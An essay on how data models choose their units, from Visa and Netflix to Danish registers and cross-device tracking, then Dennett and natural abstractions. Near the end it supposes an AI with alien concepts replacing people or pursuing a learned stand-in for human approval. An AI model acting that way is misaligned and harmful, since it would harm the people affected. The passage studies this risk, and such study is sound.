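Visa processes more than 300 billion transactions a year. They arrive in the order people pay, so purchases on different cards are mixed together. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) explains that Visa's researchers sort the transactions by card to model how cardholders behave. Their model learns to predict the next transaction on each card and the network's response to the current one, such as an approval or a refusal.

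The card is a sensible unit for this job because Visa sometimes has to approve or refuse a payment when the customer's bank is unavailable. But a card doesn't always correspond to one person. If Tom buys groceries with one card and petrol with another, the model receives two sequences, each showing only some of his habits. If he lends a card to Ruth, that card's sequence mixes his habits with hers.

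You can also read a card number directly from any transaction in the sequence, so it meets the redundancy condition for a natural latent. It fails the mediation condition, because two purchases from the same holiday are still related even when you know which card was used.

Revolut, a digital bank, uses a broader unit, a user record that combines a customer's payments, trades, app use and messages with facts such as their region and type of plan. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 26 million of these records, which contain 24 billion events. Revolut adapted the same model to six tasks, including credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendation. This is some evidence against the view that every goal needs its own boundaries. However, Revolut fixed the unit before training, so the result doesn't show whether cards or devices would have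 suited some tasks better.

Fraud researchers often want other units. According to *ID2Pattern* (2026), many systems connect accounts that share a card or a device, which could reveal that one thief controls several accounts. Keeping that network up to date takes a lot of resources, so *ID2Pattern* instead looks for patterns in the identity fields of each user's sequence. In business lending, the unit can be a business rather than a person. *CADENCE* (2026) forecasts a business's transactions to help lenders judge its cash flow.

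A streaming service's unit of data could be the paying account, the profile a viewer selects or the device that plays the film. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled two million Netflix users choosing from about 7,000 titles. Learning a separate set of preferences for every user would have taken too much computing power, so they trained one shared model to estimate a user's current preferences from their viewing history. The model stores nothing else about a user, so two users with the same history would get the same preferences.

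A later Netflix experiment compared old and new recommendation systems on 8.5 million subscribers. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) variously call them "users", "subscribers" and "members", although these words can mean different things when a family shares one subscription.

For its rules on sharing, Netflix uses another unit, the Netflix Household, which it defines as "a collection of devices" connected to the internet at the main place where somebody watches. Netflix identifies the household from the devices, the account's activity and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. Strictly speaking, this household includes Ruth and Tom's television but not Ruth and Tom. Netflix uses the definition to help decide who has to pay, since anyone who lives elsewhere must have their own account or a paid extra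 slot on someone else's.

### A register with one number per resident

Danish public records make it much easier to use the person as the unit. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) presents life2vec, a model trained on Denmark's labour and health registers. *LifeSentence* (2026), which describes a successor, reports that the registers covered six million people and that the order of events in their lives helped life2vec predict outcomes such as death.

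Denmark gives every resident a personal number, which hospitals, employers and the tax office all use. A diagnosis and a new job can therefore appear in the same sequence even though different organisations recorded them. By law, researchers can use these data only for scientific purposes, so an advertiser couldn't build its own life2vec from them.

To compare the units, suppose Tom has two payment cards and Ruth has one. The family shares a streaming account, with one profile for the parents and one for Clara.

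| Unit | Sequences for Ruth, Tom and Clara |
|---|---|
| Payment card | 3 (two for Tom, one for Ruth) |
| Bank customer | 2 (one for each adult) |
| Streaming account | 1 |
| Streaming profile | 2 (one for both parents, one for Clara) |
| Resident in a Danish-style register | 3 (one each) |

The cards and the register both produce three sequences, but they divide the family differently. Visa's model has cards and life2vec has persons because somebody had already labelled the events by card or by person, not because the models discovered those units. A better test of whether a learner would find persons on its own would be to remove the labels and see whether it could group the events by person.

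### When it helps to know who is watching

The parents' shared profile shows when a learner would have a reason to look for persons. Suppose Ruth and Tom use it equally often, and the service offers only comedies and documentaries. Ruth chooses a comedy 90% of the time, and Tom chooses a documentary 90% of the time. If the service doesn't know who is watching, the chance that the next choice is a comedy is:

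0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

No prediction can do better than a coin toss. But now suppose only one of them watches in each session. The second choice will match the first if both are that person's favourite genre or if both are exceptions:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By predicting the same genre again, the service is right 82% of the time. The first choice gives it 0.32 bits of information about the second. With more choices, the service can go by the majority so far:

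| Choices already seen in the session | Accuracy on the next choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 89% |
| Any number, if the viewer's identity is known | 90% |

If Ruth and Tom both chose comedies 90% of the time, the service would be right 90% of the time from the start. Knowing who was watching wouldn't improve its predictions, and their choices would never reveal that the profile had two users. If a coin toss decided who picked each film, the first choice also wouldn't help the service predict the second, because knowing who picked first wouldn't help predict who picked next.

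Even if viewers have different tastes, a service could reach 82% accuracy with the rule "same again", without modelling who is watching. A variable for who is watching becomes more useful as the service has more to predict. If Tom also watches later at night, turns on subtitles and stops after one episode, that single variable can replace a separate rule for each habit.

That variable might still not match a person. The service might divide Tom into two viewers if he watched documentaries alone but comedies after football, and it might merge Ruth and Clara if they had the same habits.

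### Detecting several users behind one account

People commonly share accounts. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2021) cites a survey of 5,721 people in Britain and the United States in which 65% shared a Netflix account. Song, You and Lee interviewed 31 people in South Korea for the paper, who shared 13 streaming accounts between them. Some shared casually with people they knew, while others joined an account mainly to split the cost, whatever their relationship to the other users. Anyone with the login could open the other profiles, so even a named profile might contain several people's choices. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) describes similar sharing of AI chatbot accounts among families, friends and employees.

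*Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) reports that most recommendation systems nevertheless assume that each account has one user. It reviews several ways to separate people who share an account, such as grouping similar television channels or assuming that different people watch at different times of day. *Reinforcement Learning-enhanced Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation* (2022) assumes, like the example above, that mainly one person uses an account at a time. Its method sorts an account's history into "latent users" and gives the most weight to those who best fit the latest choice.

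*Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) shows that ratings alone can reveal when an account has several users. The method flags accounts whose ratings fit two or more sets of tastes much better than one. Among 54,000 Netflix accounts that had each rated more than 500 films, it identified 4,072 with several users, or about 7.5%. The true proportion was probably higher, because the count included only accounts identified with high confidence, and people with similar tastes would be hard to detect.

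Such results are difficult to check without a record of who was watching. In *Estimating the number of household TV profiles based in customer behaviour*, Palma, McClean and colleagues (2025) studied television boxes from 228 customers of the British company BT. They estimated an average of 4.87 profiles per household using 17 measures of viewing behaviour, and 9.16 when they condensed the same measures into four variables.

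The average British household has about 2.4 people, so these profiles can't all be individuals. Some could be groups, since three people can watch television in seven combinations, and others could reflect one person's moods or habits. The estimate nearly doubled although the households hadn't changed, much as the number of groups around the lake depended on the resolution setting.

Adding another sensor can improve such estimates. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that uses device identifiers as an imperfect clue to who is watching. If Ruth usually watches on a tablet and Tom on the television, the device could help tell them apart even if they liked the same films.

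### Linking devices to people

A firm that wants to follow one person across several devices has to join records instead of splitting them. *Cross-Device Tracking* (2017), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes two ways to do this.

*Deterministic* matching uses something that identifies the customer, usually a login. If Ruth logs in to a shop on her phone and a news site on her laptop with the same email address, both sites can turn the address into the same scrambled code and send it to an advertising company. The company can then link the two devices without seeing the address.

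*Probabilistic* matching infers from behaviour which devices belong together. Devices that share an IP address probably belong to the same household. If Ruth's phone shares an address with an office computer during the day and with a home computer at night, all three are probably hers. Visits to the same unusual combination of websites can also link two devices.

Ruth's phone and the office computer match because she carries the phone to work, so the method depends partly on a body moving as a unit. At night, the same signal links her phone to Tom's because both phones use the same router. A firm needs observations from different times and places to separate the person from the household.

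The methods produce different errors. Matching by login merges everyone who shares a login, and it may count a person with two email addresses as two customers. Probabilistic matching can merge neighbours who share an internet connection, and it can lose track of a household whose IP address changes.

FTC staff tested 100 popular websites and found companies known for cross-device tracking on at least 87. Sixteen of the sites sent usernames or email addresses to other companies, in plain or scrambled form. Only three of the 100 privacy policies explicitly mentioned that the site allowed other companies to track people across devices.

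The technology and the ways to refuse it have changed since then. In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people, which sharply reduced the supply of its advertising identifiers. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an industry body, ended its cookie-based and email-based opt-out tools in September 2025, according to a notice on its page *FTC Staff Releases Report on Cross-Device Tracking*.

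### How often the links are wrong

Recent measurements suggest that many links are wrong. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) compared links from six data providers with the records of two internet companies and a television distributor, which know which customers they assigned each address to. The figures below are averages:

| Link | Accuracy | Range between providers |
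|---|---|---|
| IP address to postal address | 13% | 4% to 18% |
| IP address to email address | 16% | 7% to 30% |
| Email address to postal address | 51% | 32% to 69% |

MediaPost's *The Match Game* reports the range in the last row, which comes from an earlier Truthset study. Internet companies often reassign IP addresses, so a correct link can soon go out of date. For one real household, the providers listed 11 IP addresses over the study period, and nine were wrong.

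Errors multiply when a firm uses several links in a row. Suppose an advertiser starts with an IP address, links it to a postal address, then to an email address, and then to facts such as age and income, which are right 43% of the time. The chance that every step is correct is:

0.13 × 0.51 × 0.43 ≈ 0.03

Truthset concludes that only three cents of every advertising dollar reach the intended audience. That is probably too pessimistic for some campaigns, because an advertisement for women in their thirties can reach the wrong household and still be seen by a woman in her thirties. The sponsors also had an interest in the result. CIMM, a media-measurement group, commissioned the study with Go Addressable. Go Addressable is a trade body led by television distributors, and it promotes the more reliable identifiers those companies have (CIMM, 2025).

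The six providers were looking for much the same units, but they agreed on only 6.4% of links between IP and postal addresses. Some of the low agreement comes from differences in coverage, since a link that only one provider lists doesn't contradict the others.

*Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (Konitzer and Rothschild, 2026) checked links between devices and individuals. It used data from 2019–20, when a survey firm paid two companies, LiveRamp and Kochava, to link phones and tablets to voter records. The study compared the age and gender in each voter's record with what the device's user had reported in a survey. Among the links that Kochava labelled as individual matches, age group and gender both agreed in only 23.6% of cases.

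Some of those agreements would have been luck. With five age groups and two genders, a wrong person would match about one time in ten. If a is the observed rate of agreement and b is the rate for wrong people, the share of correct links is:

(a − b) / (1 − b) = (0.236 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 15%

The same calculation gives 13% for LiveRamp, but from only 119 links. Kochava describes its individual matches as deterministic, so a match with that label isn't necessarily reliable.

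Kochava also supplied links to whole households, returning an average of 7.9 voter records for each device it matched. If each device had one main user and every list included that user, only about 13% of the links would be right. Konitzer and Rothschild estimate that about 3% were right, which implies that the main user was on the list for roughly a quarter of the devices.

The data are too old to show how well either company performs now. But Konitzer and Rothschild point out that vendors still advertise how many records they can match, which rewards them for including doubtful links. If a shop submits 100,000 customers, a vendor that matches 90% of them with 15% accuracy has the higher match rate but reaches only 13,500 of the right people, while one that matches 40% with 90% accuracy reaches 36,000.

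### Dividuals and data doubles

Well before these systems existed, some philosophers and sociologists argued that modern institutions were replacing the individual with smaller units. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze gave the best-known version of this argument in *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990). In the older "disciplinary" societies, he writes, people moved between enclosed places such as schools, factories and prisons. Each person had a signature, which identified them as an individual, and a number, which gave their place in a mass.

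In the newer "societies of control", the important thing is a code that allows or refuses access. Individuals become "dividuals", which can be divided further, and masses become samples, data, markets or "banks". Deleuze cites medicine "without doctor or patient", which identifies people at risk before they are ill. He also writes that "man is no longer man enclosed, but man in debt", which would fit Ruth and Tom's bank file quite well.

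Another of his examples, from Félix Guattari, is a city where an electronic card opens the barriers on each street but may stop working on certain days or at certain hours. The barrier matters less than the computer that tracks where everybody is. Brusseau argues in *Deleuze's Postscript on the Societies of Control Updated for Big Data* that control now works less through such prohibitions than through incentives that people enjoy, which are based on predictions from their personal information.

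In *The Surveillant Assemblage* (2000), the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson argue that surveillance systems separate people's bodies and activities into streams of data, then reassemble the streams elsewhere as "data doubles". An insurer might set Tom's premium using a profile that combines his purchases, location and medical history, each collected by a different system. Haggerty and Ericson think a data double's accuracy matters less than whether institutions can use it to sort people and decide how to treat them.

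These ideas describe some aspects of the commercial models well. Visa can predict payments on Tom's two cards without linking them, and Netflix can recommend films from a history that doesn't belong to any one person. But a data double, unlike a dividual, requires somebody to put the pieces back together. Even in Guattari's city, the computer can track a person only if the right person carries the card.

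### Why firms still look for the person

Firms pay to match devices to people because identifying a card or device doesn't meet all their needs. For example, debts and subscriptions outlast the cards and devices linked to them. If Tom cancels a card and changes his phone, he still owes the bank the rest of his home loan, and the bank has to be able to find him. The FTC notes that firms also link devices to prevent fraud, because an unfamiliar phone might belong to the customer or to a thief.

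The law attaches many rights and duties to persons, and enforcing them makes people's behaviour easier to predict. But the holder of a right or duty isn't always a single human being. A company can borrow in its own name, and Ruth and Tom share responsibility for a single loan. A lender therefore needs to identify whoever is legally responsible, which may be a person, a couple or a business.

Consent gives firms a further reason to identify individuals. If Ruth refuses tracking on her phone, a firm that treats each device separately may continue to track her laptop. To respect her choice on both devices, the firm has to know that both are hers, which requires some of the linking she may have wanted to prevent. The FTC staff also recommended stronger protection for children's information, but a firm can't apply it to Clara's activity on a shared tablet unless the firm can tell when she is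 using it. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) notes that the technology industry still has no standard protections for shared devices or accounts.

Firms need to identify individual people for some tasks more than others. A streaming service can recommend a comedy to whoever is watching, but it needs a particular customer's authority to charge a card. Its payments team may therefore have good reason to identify that customer, while its recommendation model uses only what somebody watched last night.

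## Whether a far better predictor would still use the concept of a person

A recommendation model doesn't need the concept of a person, partly because it predicts so little of what people do. Philosophers have imagined an observer who predicts everything people do and still has no use for the concept.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you use the laws of physics to calculate what its parts will do. From the *design stance*, you assume it will do what it was designed to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

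The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this scheme. Suppose some Martians are so good at physics that they need only the first stance. They look at Wall Street, see only particles, and correctly predict the closing value of the Dow Jones index days in advance. People would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. People would then seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics.

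Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have dialled with another finger or used different words, or a different broker could have made the call, and the market would still have done the same thing next. To see the pattern, the Martians would have to recognise that all these events are ways of placing the same order.

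In a second example, a Martian competes with a human to predict what will happen after a phone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone and says, "Oh, hello dear." Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the whole journey, including the moment when the car slows down and avoids a crash five miles away. It can't explain how the human succeeded without those calculations.

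A predictor could need the concept of an order in the broker example, because the market responds to the order regardless of who places it. In the wine example, it could instead need the concept of a person who lasts over time, because the prediction depends on the same man leaving the car, buying the bottle and getting back in.

Dennett also doubts that the Martians could lack the concept of an agent. He argues that if they observe, form theories and talk to one another, they must see themselves as agents. They might still not apply the concept to people, in which case they would be able to represent the boundary of a person but would not use it.

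### What makes a pattern real

One objection is that a shortcut isn't real just because limited minds find it useful. Dennett answers that observers can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this more precise by counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, even if nobody ever finds that description.

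His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine of the dots are wrong, you can give the rule and list the exceptions at ten bits each, which takes about 90 bits plus the rule. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, the best possible code still needs only about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the pattern is gone, and usually no description is shorter than the full list.

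More than one pattern can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder, and both get rich. Like Brown, a superhuman learner could have a more accurate account of human behaviour than anyone has now, but the pattern we describe in terms of persons would still be real.

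Philosophers disagree about how much this test establishes. McAllister notes that Dennett needed a way to separate real patterns from spurious ones. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, which a pattern passes only if a short program can interpret the physical system as having it. Tom's body would probably do better on this stricter test than his joint loan with Ruth. A program could find his body from how its parts move together, but it would need many legal rules and documents to find the loan.

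Dennett's answer works as a defence of the claim that the pattern is real. It is less useful for predicting what the Martians would do, because an observer who can easily list all 900 dots doesn't need the rule. The test also isn't specific to persons, since Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams and chess computers, and it would work for a bank as well.

### The cost of doing without persons

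A more practical reason to expect the concept of a person to survive is that the Martians' method takes an enormous amount of computation. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, you could build a chess computer out of these cells. To predict its next move, you could work out a good move in your head, or you could update a few trillion cells a few hundred thousand times, roughly a billion billion updates in all. Dennett accepts that physical predictions are more accurate, but calls the effort they require "usually unbearable".

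In the discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth also argues on the basis of computation, claiming that reasoning can't be correct and use little computation without natural abstractions.

An experiment with small AI models supports this argument but also shows its limit. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a row of cells that change according to a simple rule would look many steps later. Some models could work through the steps one at a time, while others had to predict the final row directly. With little computing power, the models that predicted directly did better. They apparently had to learn about "gliders", patterns that move along the row, and what happens when gliders collide. The more computing power they had, the more of this structure they learned, at least at first.

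Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly became better, probably because they had learned the simple rule itself. Like the Martians, these models no longer needed gliders.

Finzi and colleagues think this reversal is uncommon. For natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, because simulating the world from the laws of physics is probably beyond any observer that could physically exist. Chaos makes such a simulation even harder, because errors grow so fast in ordinary air that predicting a molecule's path for one day would take about a quadrillion extra digits of precision.

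So a real superhuman learner would almost certainly need large-scale units. The argument from limited resources doesn't show that persons would be among them, because a learner with more resources could also make finer distinctions. Greenspan and colleagues describe an encouraging case from language models. When researchers use a larger sparse autoencoder, a feature for "scientist" can split into features for individual people, such as Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But the models learned from human writing, which already refers to people by name, and the added resolution was in the researchers' tool, not in the models.

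### Can a larger unit be more informative?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued, in his theory of *causal emergence*, that a coarse description of a system can contain more information about cause and effect than a detailed one. If that were true of descriptions that treat people as units, even an observer with unlimited computing power would have a reason to use the concept of a person.

His simplest case has four states. Suppose a cat is in the kitchen, the hall, the garden or a locked shed. If it is in one of the first three, an hour later it is equally likely to be in any of those three. If it is in the shed, it stays there.

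To measure how much control you have over the cat, you put it in each place equally often and calculate the mutual information between where you put it and where it is an hour later. This quantity is called *effective information*. The cat is then equally likely to end up in any of the four places, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Three times out of four, you put it somewhere from which it moves at random among three places, so an average of ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits of uncertainty remain even if you know where it started:

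effective information = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

If we merge the kitchen, hall and garden into a single state called "free", a free cat stays free and a locked-up cat stays locked up. The starting state therefore determines the result, and choosing the two states equally often gives an effective information of 1 bit. The coarser description seems more informative.

But the two experiments aren't the same. In the first, you put the cat in the shed a quarter of the time, and in the second, half the time. If you use the same weights at both levels, the advantage disappears:

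| Description | How often you choose the shed | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| Four places | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Free or locked up | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Four places | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Free or locked up | 1/2 | 1 bit |

This is a serious objection to using the measure as evidence that larger units have causal powers of their own. The extra 0.19 bits come from giving every state equal weight, and merging states changes what equal weight means. A defender could reply that equal weights are natural for someone whose only two options are to lock the cat up or let it out. That is reasonable, but it makes the best level depend on what the observer can do. The merged description is still more economical, since it gives the same control with two states instead of four.

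In *A Law of Emergence*, Chen (2025) applies a similar measure to larger systems and argues that it is highest at an intermediate scale. Averaging over a larger block removes more noise, but influences travel at a limited speed, so a very large block can't respond as a whole in a short time. In a simulated flat magnet, effective information rose from 0.03 bits for single spins to 1.46 bits for blocks 16 spins wide, then fell to 1.08 bits for blocks 32 spins wide.

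Some of the rise may come from the measure, because a single spin has only two values and so can't score more than 1 bit, while a block's average can take many values. Chen also gives every large-scale state equal weight, and expects the best scale to depend on how far ahead you want to control the system. In a second simulation, of agents that leave trails for one another, the peak was only slightly higher than the scores at other scales, given the margins of error.

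Even if the result holds generally, nobody has shown that the peak for human affairs is at the scale of a person. Chen leaves that question open by suggesting that the measure be used to decide whether a policy should target individuals, neighbourhoods or whole cities.

### Records that follow a person

The concept of a person also matters for prediction because people and institutions use it when they decide how to act. If Tom misses several loan payments, a lender in another city might refuse him a loan three years later. His body will have replaced many of its molecules by then, but the lender can still learn about the missed payments because someone recorded them under his name.

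Written records also preserve information. When players in the whispering game made one mistake in ten, almost no information reached the tenth listener. If they copied a written record instead and made one mistake in a thousand, the tenth would receive about 0.92 bits. By Wentworth's standard, a fact is a good candidate for a natural abstraction if information about it is still available that far away.

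A reader of Wentworth's early work suggested that an unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential enough agents use it, because you then need it to predict distant events. Wentworth agreed, and added that something similar can happen without agents. You can use a tree's DNA sequence to learn about all the related trees in a forest, but if it were the only tree left on Earth, you could learn nothing about anything far away from most of that sequence.

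This seems the best of the three reasons to expect a powerful learner to keep track of individual people, because it explains why facts about one person have effects far from that person's body. But it holds only while institutions organize their decisions around persons. Institutions also act on companies, accounts and couples, and the same feedback reinforces those units too. If lenders and insurers began to use a single score for each household, facts about households would have more distant effects and facts about Tom would matter less.

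A powerful AI could be one of the influential agents. If it set prices for groups of devices, anyone who wanted to predict those prices would have to know about the groups. The feedback that now favours persons could then favour units the AI had chosen.

### Yudkowsky's doubts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much less confident that an AI would share human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth thinks there is a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right. If he is, even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would use its own concept of "humans". It might replace people with something that needed fewer resources and fitted its concept but not ours.

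Yudkowsky's reply under the post was more moderate. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since these help predict the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern possible actions, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, which depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a category that an AI might lack if it never experiences effort. He considers human values heavily reflective too.

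The concept of a person seems to include all three kinds. An observer can predict and check the location of Clara's body, like the position of an electron. Whether she can be persuaded or bribed matters only to someone who might try it. Whether she has rights, or would still be Clara after a perfect copy replaced her, depends much more on the asker's values. An AI could therefore agree with people about where every body is and still disagree about who counts as a person.

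Even concepts that sound factual can be partly reflective, meaning that they depend on the mind using them. In the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one reader listed marriage as a concept that doesn't. Another, Martin Randall, disagreed. After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while Randall would say they had.

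A third commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, expects an AI that predicts human behaviour to represent human values explicitly, because treating people as agents with goals is an efficient way to predict them. This is close to Dennett's argument. But Bushnaq sees little reason for the AI's own values to be related to the human values it represents.

The same discussion includes a toy version of the Martians, an AI that models the world entirely in terms of quantum fields. It could answer a human question without needing to understand it as a person does, by simulating what would follow each sound its loudspeaker could make and then making the sound with the best result.

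One reader asked why this should matter if the AI behaves just as well. The reply was that the AI's goal would also be expressed in terms of quantum fields. While people are present, the AI can predict whether they will approve of its actions. Without them, it has to rely on whatever stand-in for "a human would approve" it learned in training. An order to protect Clara would raise the same problem, because the AI would need a rule for which parts of the fields were Clara.

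Another commenter pointed out that an AI that couldn't translate human concepts at all couldn't learn from human science books, and would have to rediscover everything by experiment. This is a good argument that any AI that learns from human records could translate at least some human concepts. It is a weaker argument against an AI that understands the books but plans using different concepts.

### Goals that leave people out

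*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) observes that an agent's goals are defined in terms of its model of the world, so even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips needs a concept of a paperclip. By the same reasoning, a system whose only goal concerns molecules, prices or traffic flows must represent those things, but its goal doesn't require it to represent people.

Dennett repeats an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt of a unit disappearing in this way. An insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Dennett suggests that "ant" is a mass term for anteaters, as "sand" is for people. The anteater depends completely on ants but has no reason to tell one from another.

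A forecaster of total consumer spending could also ignore most differences between individual people. Suppose 10,000 households each spend an amount that differs from its expected value by about 20%, independently of the others. Their total will typically differ from its expected value by only about 0.2%, so even perfect knowledge of every household would barely improve the forecast.

### Molecules, markets and networks

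These arguments apply differently to learners that work at different scales:

| Learner | Could it represent persons? | Would it need to? | Would it privilege them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular | Yes, if its data link samples from the same body | Not within a cell, but often for predictions across a body | Probably not, unless its task concerns patients |
| Economic | Yes, if its records can be linked | As a kind of agent, often; as particular individuals, sometimes | For some loans and contracts, but not for most market totals |
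| Network | Yes, if it can link several networks | Not for total traffic, but often for what people carry between networks | Only if its task depends on those links |

A molecular learner could predict how a protein folds without any concept of a person. It would have more trouble predicting when a molecule of aspirin will get from a shop into Ruth's blood. As with the wine in Mrs Gardner's story, chemistry does little to explain the path, but it is easy to predict if you know that Ruth has a headache and is passing a chemist's. Her body also connects events in her blood with events in her liver. Still, a learner that spent most of its time on proteins and cells would probably use those as its default units, and use the concept of a person only when a prediction required it.

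The stockbroker is the most useful example for an economic learner, which usually needs to know how many orders there will be at each price. For that purpose, one broker can stand in for another. The learner would still benefit from the general idea of someone who believes and wants things. Dennett points out that someone using the intentional stance can't predict a trader's exact purchases, but can confidently predict that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today. The learner would also have to track a few particular people, such as the head of a central bank, whose decisions don't average out. If it handled loans, it would focus on whoever has to repay them, which might be Ruth and Tom together.

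A network learner predicts flows, such as phone calls, road traffic or the spread of a disease. Its natural units might be busy junctions and groups of places with many links between them, like the regions in the telephone map of Britain. Tom would be only one of many sources of traffic. But to predict the spread of flu, the learner would have good reason to treat him as one unit, because the same body goes to both his office and the family's breakfast table. If it represented his work phone and his home router as two unrelated points, it would miss the route by which the virus got from his office to Clara's school.
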